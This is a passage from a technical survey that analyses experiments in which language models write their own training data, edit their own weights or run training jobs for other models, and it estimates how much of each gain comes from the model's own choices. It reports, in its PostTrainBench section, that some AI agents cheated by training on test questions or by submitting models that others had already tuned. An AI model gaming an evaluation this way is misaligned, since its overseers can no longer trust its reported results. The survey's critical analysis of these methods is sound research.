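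3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The program repeats the fine-tuning and the test three times for each self-edit and averages the scores.
4. The program keeps the best of the five self-edits for each passage and discards the copies. It then fine-tunes the model itself to write self-edits like the 50 it kept.

The inner loop teaches a copy of the model the facts, and the outer loop teaches the model to write text that is easier to learn from. The outer loop uses a very simple kind of reinforcement learning. The best self-edit for each passage gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable. Text that helps one version of the model may not help the next, so the reward depends on the model's current weights and every round needs new self-edits.

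After two rounds, they tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one test, the model learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 together:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Each passage separately | All 200 together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
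| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When Qwen learned each passage separately, SEAL's text beat text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, by only 0.7 points. That is about seven questions, so the two are practically level. SEAL's lead was clearer when Qwen learned all the passages together, but in that test even the untrained Qwen model's text beat GPT-4.1's. A stronger model evidently doesn't always write better training text for a weaker one. SEAL also had two rounds of training in what helps Qwen learn, which GPT-4.1 did not have.

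The prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate passages and four other prompts:

| What the prompt asks for | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
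| The passage rewritten in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage gave a score of 49.4%, higher than the original prompt gave after two rounds of training. Asking for a long list worked almost as well. GPT-4.1's text came from the original prompt, so its score might also have risen with a better prompt. Training still helped with every prompt, but the gain for the long list was only 2.5 points, below the roughly 6 to 11 that the paper reports for all cases.

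### SEAL: choosing settings

In a second experiment, the self-edit consists of training settings. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is given a puzzle from ARC, a test that requires working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model makes four yes-or-no choices about how to create extra examples, for instance by rotating or resizing the grids. It also chooses a learning rate, how many times to go through the examples, and whether to train on all tokens or only on the answer. A copy of the model trains with these settings and then attempts the puzzle.

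Before reinforcement learning, 8 of the model's 40 self-edits (20%) led to the right answer. Afterwards, 29 of 40 (72.5%) did. These figures are weak evidence of the model's general ability at ARC, because Zweiger and colleagues picked the eight test puzzles for being solvable with good settings. A single combination of settings that people had worked out solved all eight, so the model may have learned one good combination rather than how to fit the settings to each puzzle.

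In both SEAL and its follow-up with Qwen3-8B, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model chooses only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The follow-up points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

### Cost and forgetting

SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model to get a single reward, whereas checking a mathematics answer against a key takes almost no computing. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repetitions needs 750 fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. People also have to supply questions with known answers for every training passage, to test whether the text the model wrote to train itself was any good.

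SEAL is also prone to forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn a series of passages without resetting its weights, and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. The reward doesn't discourage forgetting, because the reward for each self-edit depends only on how well the model answers questions about that edit's passage.

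SEAL learns to make better later edits, as the rise from 39.7% to 47.0% indicates. The trained model also did the learning in that test, so a small part of the rise could come from its having become easier to teach. Progress slowed after the second round, which Zweiger and colleagues attribute to the model settling on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. The model became a better editor through a separate outer loop that the researchers designed, not through learning the passages, because the program discarded the copies of the model that had learned them.

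### Writing training jobs for another model

A model that plans a whole training run has more to decide. Dan Austin, a software engineer at Microsoft, released a public experiment of this kind, ai-trains-ai, in July 2026. Austin describes the trained model under an account name, Danau5tin, in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*. The trainer is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose 35 billion parameters put it slightly above the small range. It learns to write training jobs for Qwen models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters:

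1. The trainer receives a task description, such as teaching a small model to handle requests that take several steps.
2. It writes the training examples, the rules for scoring attempts and the tools that the small model may use. It also picks one of the two small models and settings such as the learning rate.
3. A program checks that the job can run and then trains the small model with GRPO. The trainer gets only one try and can't revise the job after seeing the result.
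4. The small model takes a hidden test, and the result goes into the trainer's reward.
5. GRPO updates the trainer.

*AI Trains AI* (2026), an outside analysis of the project, gives the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.35\,v + 0.60\,q + 0.05\,s$$

Here v measures how efficiently the trainer arrives at a valid job, q measures the quality of the result, and s measures training speed. Quality combines the small model's test score with its improvement over the better of the two untrained models. A job that runs smoothly but doesn't improve the small model can therefore still score about a third of the maximum.

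Over 54 steps and about 1,750 real training jobs, the trainer's reward rose from about zero to a peak of 0.63 and ended at 0.55. The trainer first learned the easier part, which was to submit fewer invalid jobs, while the small models it trained got no better. The quality score rose only in the second half, from about 0.30 to 0.41.

The trainer chose the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 42% of jobs at first and 95% later. This was sensible but took little insight, since it could look up how well both models did before training. It also set advanced options, such as the sampling temperature and the optimizer, in about 78% of jobs, up from 21%. Without ablations, nobody can tell which of these settings helped.

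Austin left one kind of task, sorting incident reports, out of the trainer's practice to test whether its skill would transfer. Over ten runs at each stage, the average reward was 0.399 before training, 0.438 at the second stage, 0.545 at step 34 and 0.492 at the end. Austin released the step-34 version because it had the highest average on this task, though according to the model description, averages of ten runs are noisy.

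This is close to a direct test of whether a model has become better at improving models, because the trainer works with the same two small models before and after its own training. The result is encouraging but has other possible explanations. The reward includes credit for valid jobs, so some of what carried over to the new task may be skill at writing jobs that run. If the trained version chose the larger model more often on the new task, it also used more computing per job, which could explain part of the result.

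Austin chose the task types, the hidden tests, the reward formula, the two small models, the tools and the budget beforehand. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the project's code. The training depends heavily on these parts. In an earlier run, a program meant to detect whether the small model used its tools looked for the tool's name in the wrong place, so a component worth 0.4 of the score never registered anything, though the reward still rose. Austin found the error, discarded the trained versions and started again.

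The trainer never writes a job for itself, and the small models never become trainers, so the trainer's improvement as a planner doesn't feed back into its own training. To test for such feedback, Austin would have to let the trainer plan the training of a copy of itself, then check whether that copy writes better jobs.

### Frontis-MA1 and Ornith

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, trains a model to build machine-learning programs for practical problems, for example predicting a quantity from a table of data. It starts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Austin used. The developers collected 5,758 tasks on which a program can run the model's code and score the result. Using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, they taught the model four operations:

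- draft a new program,
- improve an existing one,
- fix one that fails,
- combine parts of several programs.

When the trained model works on a new task, a search program written by the developers repeatedly picks earlier attempts and prompts the model to apply one of these operations. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of data-science competitions, each task was limited to 12 hours on one consumer GPU. With the same search program, training raised the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.39% to 60.61%. The share for a second model with 30 billion parameters rose from 34.85% to 53.03%, so the gain doesn't depend on one starting model. An improved search program raised the main model's share to 71.21%.

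On another test, NatureBench Lite, which differs more from the training tasks, the search program matters at least as much as the training. The original model matched the best known result on 50% of tasks, and the trained model did so on 70%. Switching to the developers' search program without changing the model raised the share from 20% to 50%.

The developers call this work a step toward recursive self-improvement, which they define as a loop in which each upgraded system further improves the process that produces its successors. Frontis-MA1 improves its programs during a search while its own weights stay the same. Its benchmark gains are evidence of a useful skill but not of this loop, because they don't show that the trained model would produce a better successor than the original model would.

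According to MindStudio's *Ornith-1.5's Self-Improvement Loop*, the open-weight model Ornith-1.5 generates its own training tasks and builds the scaffolding for attempting them, which is the code that surrounds a model and lets it act. Reinforcement learning then uses the resulting attempts. A better model could in principle write better tasks and scaffolding for the next round. To test this, the developers would have to train the same model separately on the tasks and scaffolding from an earlier version and a later one, then compare the results.

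### Editing weights without gradients

Reinforcement learning computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move every weight so that rewarded attempts become more likely. In November 2026, several groups instead had models edit their own weights, after GPT-6 Astra had improved a small model by editing that model's weights as if they were code. In these experiments, a model looks at some of its weights, proposes a change and tests it. The test shows only whether that change helped, whereas a gradient gives a direction for billions of weights at once.

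Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, and Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, used Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, used one with 0.8 billion. All the test problems are mathematical:

| Method | Test | Before | After | Which model writes the next edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
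| Self-rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | 490 unseen problems | 57.2% | 63.8% | The original |
| SELFWRITE (Zhang and Li) | 500 unseen problems | 76.30% | 77.75% | The edited one |
| Self-WSP (Ling and colleagues) | GSM8K | 11.8% | 62.2% | The edited one |
| Self-WSP (Ling and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 7.0% | 32.2% | The edited one |

The Self-WSP figures come from the best of many runs. Ling and colleagues also chose several runs in advance and tested them whatever the outcome. Those runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

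### What the edits repaired

Most of the large gains came from getting the model to finish its answers. The 0.8-billion-parameter model tends to get stuck repeating itself, and before any editing it failed to finish about 90% of questions within 32,000 tokens. Nearly every answer that an edit corrected had previously been unfinished. An edit that stops the repetition can therefore raise accuracy fivefold without teaching the model any mathematics.

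The 27-billion-parameter model in the self-rewriting experiment had a milder form of the same problem. On one test question, it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the 16,384-token limit. Its best edit added 0.5 to one group of numbers in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text so far, and the numbers help control how quickly older text fades from that summary. After this edit, fewer answers hit the token limit.

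The model found its changes by experiment. In an earlier session, it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and tried to weaken the difference. Its first attempts, in late layers, made things worse. A slight change in an early layer raised accuracy on the unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. The copy solved none of 200 test problems. The model located the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values. That change alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%, but the model also changed 19 healthy matrices, and accuracy after the full repair was only 33.0%.

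It is less clear what SELFWRITE fixed. Its final model solved 84.8% of the 500 test problems at least once in four attempts, up from 82.6%, a gain of 11 problems. Answers were again limited to 16,384 tokens, so some of the gain could also come from more answers finishing within the limit.

### How much the accept-or-reject test contributes

In Self-WSP, the model proposes a change to itself, and a program tests the edited copy on practice questions with known answers. If the copy solves enough additional questions, it replaces the model. The model made 11,580 proposals. The program discarded 69% of them as invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the prompt, and kept 12% of the rest. The model's explanations for its edits were often nonsense; one full explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11."

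Ling and colleagues replaced the editor with a program that proposed random changes. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for self-editing under the same conditions. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same budget and reached 13.6% with a budget about 70% larger. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than random ones on MATH-500 but no better on GSM8K, and much of the improvement came from the program's selection.

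The order in which the model saw its weight matrices and other arrays mattered even more. In those runs, the order was random. When the researchers listed the arrays by layer and used more practice questions for each decision, the best GSM8K score rose to 61.0%. The share of edits in the first layer rose from 2.9% to 62%. The model seems to have picked what came first, and the first layer happened to contain numbers that could stop the repetition. Random search hasn't been tested in the same way with the ordered list.

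The acceptance test is also sometimes wrong. With the random list and small practice batches, accuracy on separate questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds in which the test accepted an edit.

Self-rewriting leaves more of the decision to the model. During a session, the model tests its edits and selects one to keep. A program checks that edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then submits or withdraws it. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The three edits it submitted gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, an average of 1.4 points per session if withdrawals count as zero.

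Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so the three edits could have come in any order, with a one in six chance of running from worst to best. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes improve itself, but because no improved model wrote an edit, it can't show whether improved models make better ones.

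In each generation of SELFWRITE, the current model writes eight candidate edits, and a program scores them on 500 hidden problems. The best edit becomes permanent if it beats the current model, and the edited model then writes the next eight. Picking the best of eight exaggerates progress on the hidden problems. If all eight edits were useless and their measured effects varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still appear to gain about 0.7 points on average. The five generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points on those problems, for a total of 2.50. The total gain on the separate test set was only 1.45 points, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000.

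The edited models kept finding improvements until the fourth generation, but their gains were smaller than the original model's. They may have been worse editors, or earlier edits may already have made the easiest repairs. Ling and colleagues separated these possibilities in Self-WSP by having the original model write every edit while only the solver changed. On average, this worked about as well as having the edited model write the edits, so self-editing made the 0.8-billion-parameter model a better solver but not a better editor. Zhang and Li report no such comparison for SELFWRITE.

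## How much of the gain comes from the model's own choices

When Ling and colleagues replaced the editor in Self-WSP with a program that made random changes, much of the gain remained, so testing the edits mattered more than the model's skill in proposing them. Researchers can measure how much another of a model's choices in a training loop contributes by running the loop as designed, running it again with a substitute making that choice, and comparing the gains.

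### The size of one contribution

The share of the gain that depends on a choice is

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{sub}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where S_full is the score after the complete method, S_sub the score with the substitute, and S_base the score before training. If a model improves from 40% to 60%, but only to 55% with a substitute, the share is 5/20, or 25%. A negative share means that the substitute chose better than the model. A share above 100% means that training with the substitute left the model worse than before.

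In Self-WSP, random edits did slightly better on GSM8K than the model's own edits, so the model's proposals account for −4% of the gain. On MATH-500, they account for 100% of the gain if random editing gets the same budget, and 36% if random editing gets a budget about 70% larger.

The meaning of the model's share of the gain also depends on what replaces its choices in the comparison. Using choices from a frozen version of the model shows whether it helped to keep training the part that chooses, while using random choices shows whether the model chooses better than chance. Using people's choices tests whether the model can replace their work, and using a stronger model's choices shows how much the gain could grow with better choices.

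SEAL, in which a model writes the text it will train on, allows several of these comparisons. When Qwen2.5-7B learned each passage separately, its score rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. The scores that Zweiger and colleagues report for other training texts give these shares:

| What replaces the trained model's text | Score | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the passage alone) | 33.5% | 94% |
| The untrained model's text | 39.7% | 51% |
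| GPT-4.1's text | 46.3% | 5% |
| The untrained model's text, with a prompt to rewrite the passage | 49.4% | −17% |

Nearly all of the gain depended on having some extra text, and about half depended on training the model to write that text. Hardly any depended on Qwen writing it instead of GPT-4.1. A better prompt from the designers would have added more than the reinforcement learning did.

In SEAL's puzzle experiment, the success rate was 0% without any training on the puzzle, 20% with training settings the model chose before reinforcement learning, and 72.5% with settings it chose afterwards. Learning to choose settings therefore accounted for 72% of the gain. If the baseline is people's best settings instead of the untrained model's, the share is −38%, because people's settings did better than the trained model's. However, the researchers had picked the puzzles because good settings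 could solve them.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Suppose a method gains 10 points from a proposer and a filter that work only together. Removing either one loses all 10 points, so each has a share of 100%. If either one could produce the whole gain alone, removing just one would lose no points, and both shares would be zero.

For two components A and B, let G be the gain with both, and g_A and g_B the gains with only one of them. Then

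$$\text{share}_A + \text{share}_B = \frac{G-g_B}{G} + \frac{G-g_A}{G} = 1 + \frac{G-g_A-g_B}{G}$$

The total exceeds 100% when the components' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and is below 100% when their effects partly overlap.

*Spatial-Zero* (2026) reports all the runs needed to divide the gain from training two components fairly between them. It trains Qwen3.5-4B, a model that takes images as input, on spatial problems it generates itself. A proposer writes tasks, a coder turns them into scenes, and a solver answers. Freezing the proposer lowered the average score by 1.16 points, freezing the coder by 0.83, and freezing both by 1.63. The two separate losses add up to 1.99 points, more than the loss from freezing both, so training either component helps more when the other is also being trained.

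One way to divide the 1.63 points is to average each component's contribution over the possible orders of adding the components. Training the proposer adds 0.80 points if the coder is still frozen and 1.16 if the coder is already training, for an average of 0.98. The coder's average is 0.65, and the two add up to 1.63. These averages are called Shapley values in game theory. Calculating them requires a run for every combination of components, or 4 runs for two components and 32 for five. Most papers therefore remove one component at a time, and the shares they report need not add up to the total gain.

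### Absolute Zero's proposer and exercises

Absolute Zero, in which one model writes and solves small Python exercises, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 39.8 to 46.8. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also trained four reduced versions:

| Change | Score | Share of the 7.0-point gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training of the proposer role | 45.4 | 20% |
| No earlier exercises in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 | 43% |
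| No induction exercises | 43.8 | 43% |
| Deduction exercises only | 43.3 | 50% |

The extra reward for proposing exercises therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Without that reward, the model still chose the exercises, so this fifth isn't the share due to its choices. The proposer also kept changing, because it shares its weights with the solver, which was still being trained.

To measure how much the model's choice of exercises contributes to the gain, researchers would have to take programs from another source and put them through the same checks. The nearest comparison is with SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained the same base model on human-made mathematics problems. Using these as substitutes would put the share of the gain due to the model's choice at 7% and −26%, but they also differed in subject, training method and number of problems.

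The largest measured shares of the gain come from the designers' decisions. One was to use three exercise types. Using only one removed half of the gain, and most of the loss was in mathematics, even though every exercise was a program. With only deduction exercises, the mathematics average fell by 6.4 points and the programming average by 0.6. The designers also decided to show the proposer earlier exercises, although the model had written nearly all of them itself.

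These shares are uncertain. Two of the six mathematics tests are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and one AIME answer changes the overall average by about 0.28 points. Five answers could therefore account for the whole 1.4-point effect of training the proposer. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, as some did in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard error of the difference between two runs would be 1.4 points, as large as the effect.

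The ablations also used only one model size. In the Coder versions, the total gain grew from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion, and the shares of that gain might change with size too.

### What people fixed in Absolute Zero

Within a run, the model wrote the programs, inputs and descriptions, and it solved the exercises. People fixed the following:

- **The starting point:** the base model, the first example program, and the size of the initial stock of exercises. They also removed comments and global variables from the programs in that stock.
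- **The kind of task:** short Python programs, the three exercise types, and the rule that an induction exercise shows half of its input-output pairs and hides the rest.
- **The checks:** the tests for crashes, unsafe packages and inconsistent output, and the rules that decide whether two answers are equal.
- **The prompts:** their wording, the number of earlier exercises they include, and the instruction to write something different. A program picks the earlier exercises at random.
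- **The rewards:** the formula that favours difficult but solvable exercises, a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted response, and a penalty of 1 for a badly formatted one.
- **The updates:** the algorithm, a learning rate of one millionth, and 64 examples per step for each combination of role and exercise type. If the model writes too few valid exercises, the program fills the batch with old ones.
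- **The evaluation:** the nine benchmarks and the way of averaging them.

An appendix to the paper describes several other ideas that the researchers tried without success. This trial and error was also a human contribution, but an ablation of the final system can't measure it.

Other papers give an idea of how much the designers' decisions can matter. In SPICE, whose proposer writes questions from web documents, the choice of reward formula accounts for 46% of the gain when compared with using Absolute Zero's formula. In R-Zero, the designers' penalty for similar questions accounts for 51% of the gain.

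### Frozen proposers in later systems

Several papers since Absolute Zero have compared training the proposer with freezing it completely, and training gave better results each time. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions with a search engine, shows a likely reason. With a frozen proposer, the solver's average reward soon levelled off near 0.9, which means it had mastered most of the tasks. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also found lower scores with a frozen proposer across several models and benchmarks, and gives the same explanation.

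*Skill Self-Play* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct to use software tools, with a proposer that draws on a growing library of skills. Freezing the proposer lowered the overall score by 2.1 points, freezing the library lowered it by 2.3, and having a program pick skills uniformly at random lowered it by 1.9. Self-play studies rarely test a random substitute for one of the system's choices. Freezing the proposer lowered one component of the tests by 10.0 points and the others by 0.2 to 3.3.

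Filters built by designers can have effects of about the same size. *V-Zero* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on questions it writes about images. Removing the program that selects questions by difficulty lowered one of the model's two average scores from 61.9 to 59.8 and the other from 46.9 to 45.8. A trained proposer and a difficulty filter may partly do the same job, since both can keep the tasks from becoming too easy.

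SPICE also substituted a stronger model, a fixed Qwen3-32B, to write the questions. Qwen3-4B-Base then lost 1.9 points of its 9.1-point gain, or 21%, while Qwen3-8B-Base lost 54% of its gain. The share lost by one model can therefore differ greatly from the share lost by another, even within one family. The substitution also changed two things at once, because Qwen3-32B was a stronger writer but didn't adapt to the solver.

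### Choosing what to read

A model may also choose what to study while it works on a problem. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to prove mathematical statements using a textbook. It can look at the table of contents, search for words and read whole sections. The model has 35 billion parameters, slightly above the small range.

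After reinforcement learning, the model that chose its own reading proved 79.5% of the statements, up from 51.5%. A version that received sections from an automatic search before it began proved 73.1%, and one without a book proved 68.5%. Each version had trained under its own conditions. Replacing the model's choices with the fixed search lowered the result by 6.4 points, or 23% of the 28.0-point gain.

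The untrained model did better with the fixed search, scoring 62.2%. With that as the base score, the share is 37%. Researchers should therefore state which untrained score they use, especially if the untrained model can't yet handle its tools.

Much of this result also depends on rewards that the designers added. When Kong and colleagues rewarded only correct proofs, the share of attempts in which the model opened the book fell from 36.9% before training to 6.7%. Its final score was 74.9%, only 1.8 points above the fixed search. The full method adds a bonus for correct attempts that use the book, and a frozen copy of the model judges whether each use was worthwhile. With these additions, the model opened the book in 58.4% of attempts, and it still chose which sections to read.

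### Stronger models as choosers

A small model might choose badly because it lacks ability, or because the choice has little effect on training. Giving the same choice to a much stronger model helps tell these explanations apart.

*LLMZero* (2026) uses a language model to tune the settings of a GRPO run. The language model repeatedly reads measurements from training, proposes new settings and stops unpromising runs. With default settings, the trained model scored 44.0%. It scored 61.5% when Claude Opus 4.8 chose the settings, 55.5% with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 39.5%, below the default, with the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

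When Opus saw only the reward and none of the other measurements, the result was 49.5%. Measured from the default run, access to those measurements accounts for 69% of the gain. A random search with the same budget would show how much the model's choices improve on chance, but the paper argues against running without a model to make the choices, because that would leave only a random or grid search.

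### AutoScaffold

In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a frozen GPT-5.5 writes advice for a smaller model during reinforcement learning. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reviews the smaller model's attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes advice for each type of task. A program tests the smaller model on reserved tasks with the new advice, with the old advice and with none. GPT-5.5 then decides what to keep. The smaller model gets no advice in the final test.

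The main ablations use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld:

| Training | Tasks completed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.1% | – |
| AutoScaffold | 93.9% | – |
| Reinforcement learning without advice | 86.7% | 8% |
| Advice in every attempt | 86.0% | 9% |
| Advice based on a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% | 10% |
| New advice used without testing it | 79.8% | 16% |
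| Fixed advice from another project | 78.6% | 17% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain. Removing all advice lowered the score by 7.2 points, while keeping the advice without testing it lowered the score by 14.1, so untested advice was worse than none. Fixed advice written for another project was also worse than none. GPT-5.5's advice was therefore useful only within a procedure that people had designed to catch bad advice.

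The score without advice comes from another paper, which seems to average the six task types differently. AutoScaffold's score is a plain average, and the same average of the other paper's six scores is 84.6%, so the advice would add 9.4 points rather than 7.2. Advice in every attempt and advice based on a fixed sample would then be slightly better than none, but untested and fixed advice would still be worse.

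Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the revisions more directly. At several points between steps 20 and 80, they made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more steps. One copy got the revised advice, one kept the previous advice and one got none. The revised advice worked best at every point. Because the copies started with identical weights, earlier training can't explain the difference.

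The advice also helped in mathematics, where it raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average from 68.7% with GRPO alone to 70.1%. The untrained model scored 65.8%, so the advice accounts for 33% of the total gain. The advice included the opening parts of verified solutions, so the student received extra help beyond the chooser's judgement.

### AutoMaster

In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra decides how a fixed teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, should demonstrate tasks to student models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. It writes instructions for the teacher, such as testing a repair under several conditions, and then selects 512 demonstrations. The students learn by imitating these demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

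Better results might come just from choosing better tasks. To test this, the researchers trained students on the teacher's ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks, with the same number per task. They also trained students on a random selection of successful demonstrations. The tests cover work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench), web research (BrowseComp) and building software from documentation (Doc2Repo). The last column gives the share of AutoMaster's gain that remains unexplained by the choice of tasks:

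| Test and student | Untrained | Random successes | Same tasks | AutoMaster | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench, 4B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 18.0% | 28.1% | 82% |
| Terminal-Bench, 9B | 25.5% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 35.6% | 78% |
| BrowseComp, 4B | 33.7% | 43.2% | 44.3% | 46.1% | 15% |
| BrowseComp, 9B | 35.5% | 46.8% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 7% |
| Doc2Repo, 4B | 21.4% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 33.7% | 11% |
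| Doc2Repo, 9B | 33.4% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% | 52% |

The choice of tasks explains most of the gain in web research but little of it in terminal work. Failed demonstrations may account for part of this difference. To match the tasks exactly, Chen, Sun and colleagues had to include failed attempts by the teacher. These made up about 20% of the matched demonstrations for terminal work and 9% to 12% for web research, whereas all of AutoMaster's demonstrations in both areas succeeded.

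Removing either the instructions or the selection lowered every score. For the smaller student on Terminal-Bench, the instructions' share of the gain, measured by removing them, is 85% and the selection's is 64%, which add up to 149%. With either one removed, this student did worse than with random successes, so GPT-6 Astra's choices helped it only in combination.

AutoMaster also had an advantage over the comparison runs because it trained up to five versions of each student, received their benchmark results and attempts after each round, and chose one version to report. The best round beat the first by 2.2 to 4.9 points, while AutoMaster's lead over random successes was 1.4 to 9.0 points. Choosing by test score may therefore explain a considerable part of that lead. For the smaller student, the confidence intervals for the lead on BrowseComp and Doc2Repo include zero.

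### Agents that run the whole training

Strong models can also take over most of the decisions at once. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agents had to find data, choose a method and write the training code themselves. The study paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 combinations.

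In March 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their makers had tuned. The agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the makers' versions. Some agents cheated, for example by training on test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already tuned.

A few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the base models' average to 18.1%. That increase is about two-thirds of the best agent's gain, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The developers' own tuned versions are also an imperfect comparison, because they were trained with far more computing power but had to serve many purposes, while each agent could concentrate on one test. On a test of calling software functions, one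 agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version.

Agents have improved quickly since then. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 39.02% for its own system, which uses the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The higher score closes 72% of the gap to the makers' versions, twice the figure from March. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may do better.

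Using a model that makes better choices explains only part of TrainExplorer's score. The same model, GLM-5.2, scored 31.70% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, so TrainExplorer's procedure accounts for 23% of the gain. The procedure makes the agent plan with a library of more than 300 research papers and change one part of the training at a time. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, removing the planning lowered the score from 37.77% to 32.51%, and removing the one-change rule lowered it to 34.22%. People designed the procedure and set the criteria for the library, and the papers record what earlier researchers had learned about training.

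Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, found that procedure had a larger effect. Their agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had 24 hours and the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs to improve Qwen3.5-4B on each of 11 tasks. The procedure required it to identify the model's main weakness, compare published remedies and test the chosen one on a small scale before full training. The base version's average score rose from 34.08% to 52.38%, compared with 40.94% when Opus had the same resources but not the procedure. The procedure therefore accounts for 62% of the gain. For the version that Alibaba had already tuned, it accounts for 67%.

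The researchers then replaced each part of the procedure with a simpler one and tested the tuned version on five tasks. Its average score was 48.18% before training and 60.41% after training with the full procedure.

| Simplified part | Score | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the main weakness | 52.70% | 63% |
| Comparing remedies | 54.92% | 45% |
| Testing on a small scale | 50.69% | 79% |

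The shares add up to 187%, which is possible because the parts depend on each other. For example, a good diagnosis is of little use if the training code fails. The 63% is doubtful because three of the five scores behind it match, to two decimal places, scores that Yao and colleagues report for Codex, a different system, on the same tests. This is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What these experiments have not separated

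None of these experiments compares a trained proposer with a random source of equally difficult tasks that pass the same checks. Freezing a proposer changes the difficulty, variety and subject matter of its tasks together. The losses of 1 to 2 points could therefore mean that the model had learned which tasks are worth practising, or only that its tasks had stayed hard enough, which a simple program that adjusts difficulty might achieve equally well.

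The effect of the model's choices is also hard to separate from the effect of what it learned in pretraining. Replacing the proposer with a random generator would remove that knowledge along with the choices, while using a stronger model would add knowledge.

The strong models that make the training decisions in LLMZero, AutoScaffold and AutoMaster are commercial models that are not themselves trained in the loops they direct. These papers show that a better model can make better training decisions, but not that a small model's own training would improve its decisions. Ling and colleagues tested this directly in Self-WSP and found that it did not.

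## What small-model experiments can show about larger systems

In Self-WSP, a model with 0.8 billion parameters edited its own weights and became better at mathematics but no better at editing. A larger model might have improved at both. Most self-improvement experiments leave the same doubt about larger models because they use only one or two models, of sizes a university can afford, though a few have compared several sizes.

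### Results by model size

Zhao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves small Python exercises, on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and on one Llama model:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 40.7% | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 40.2% → 50.4% | 10.2 |
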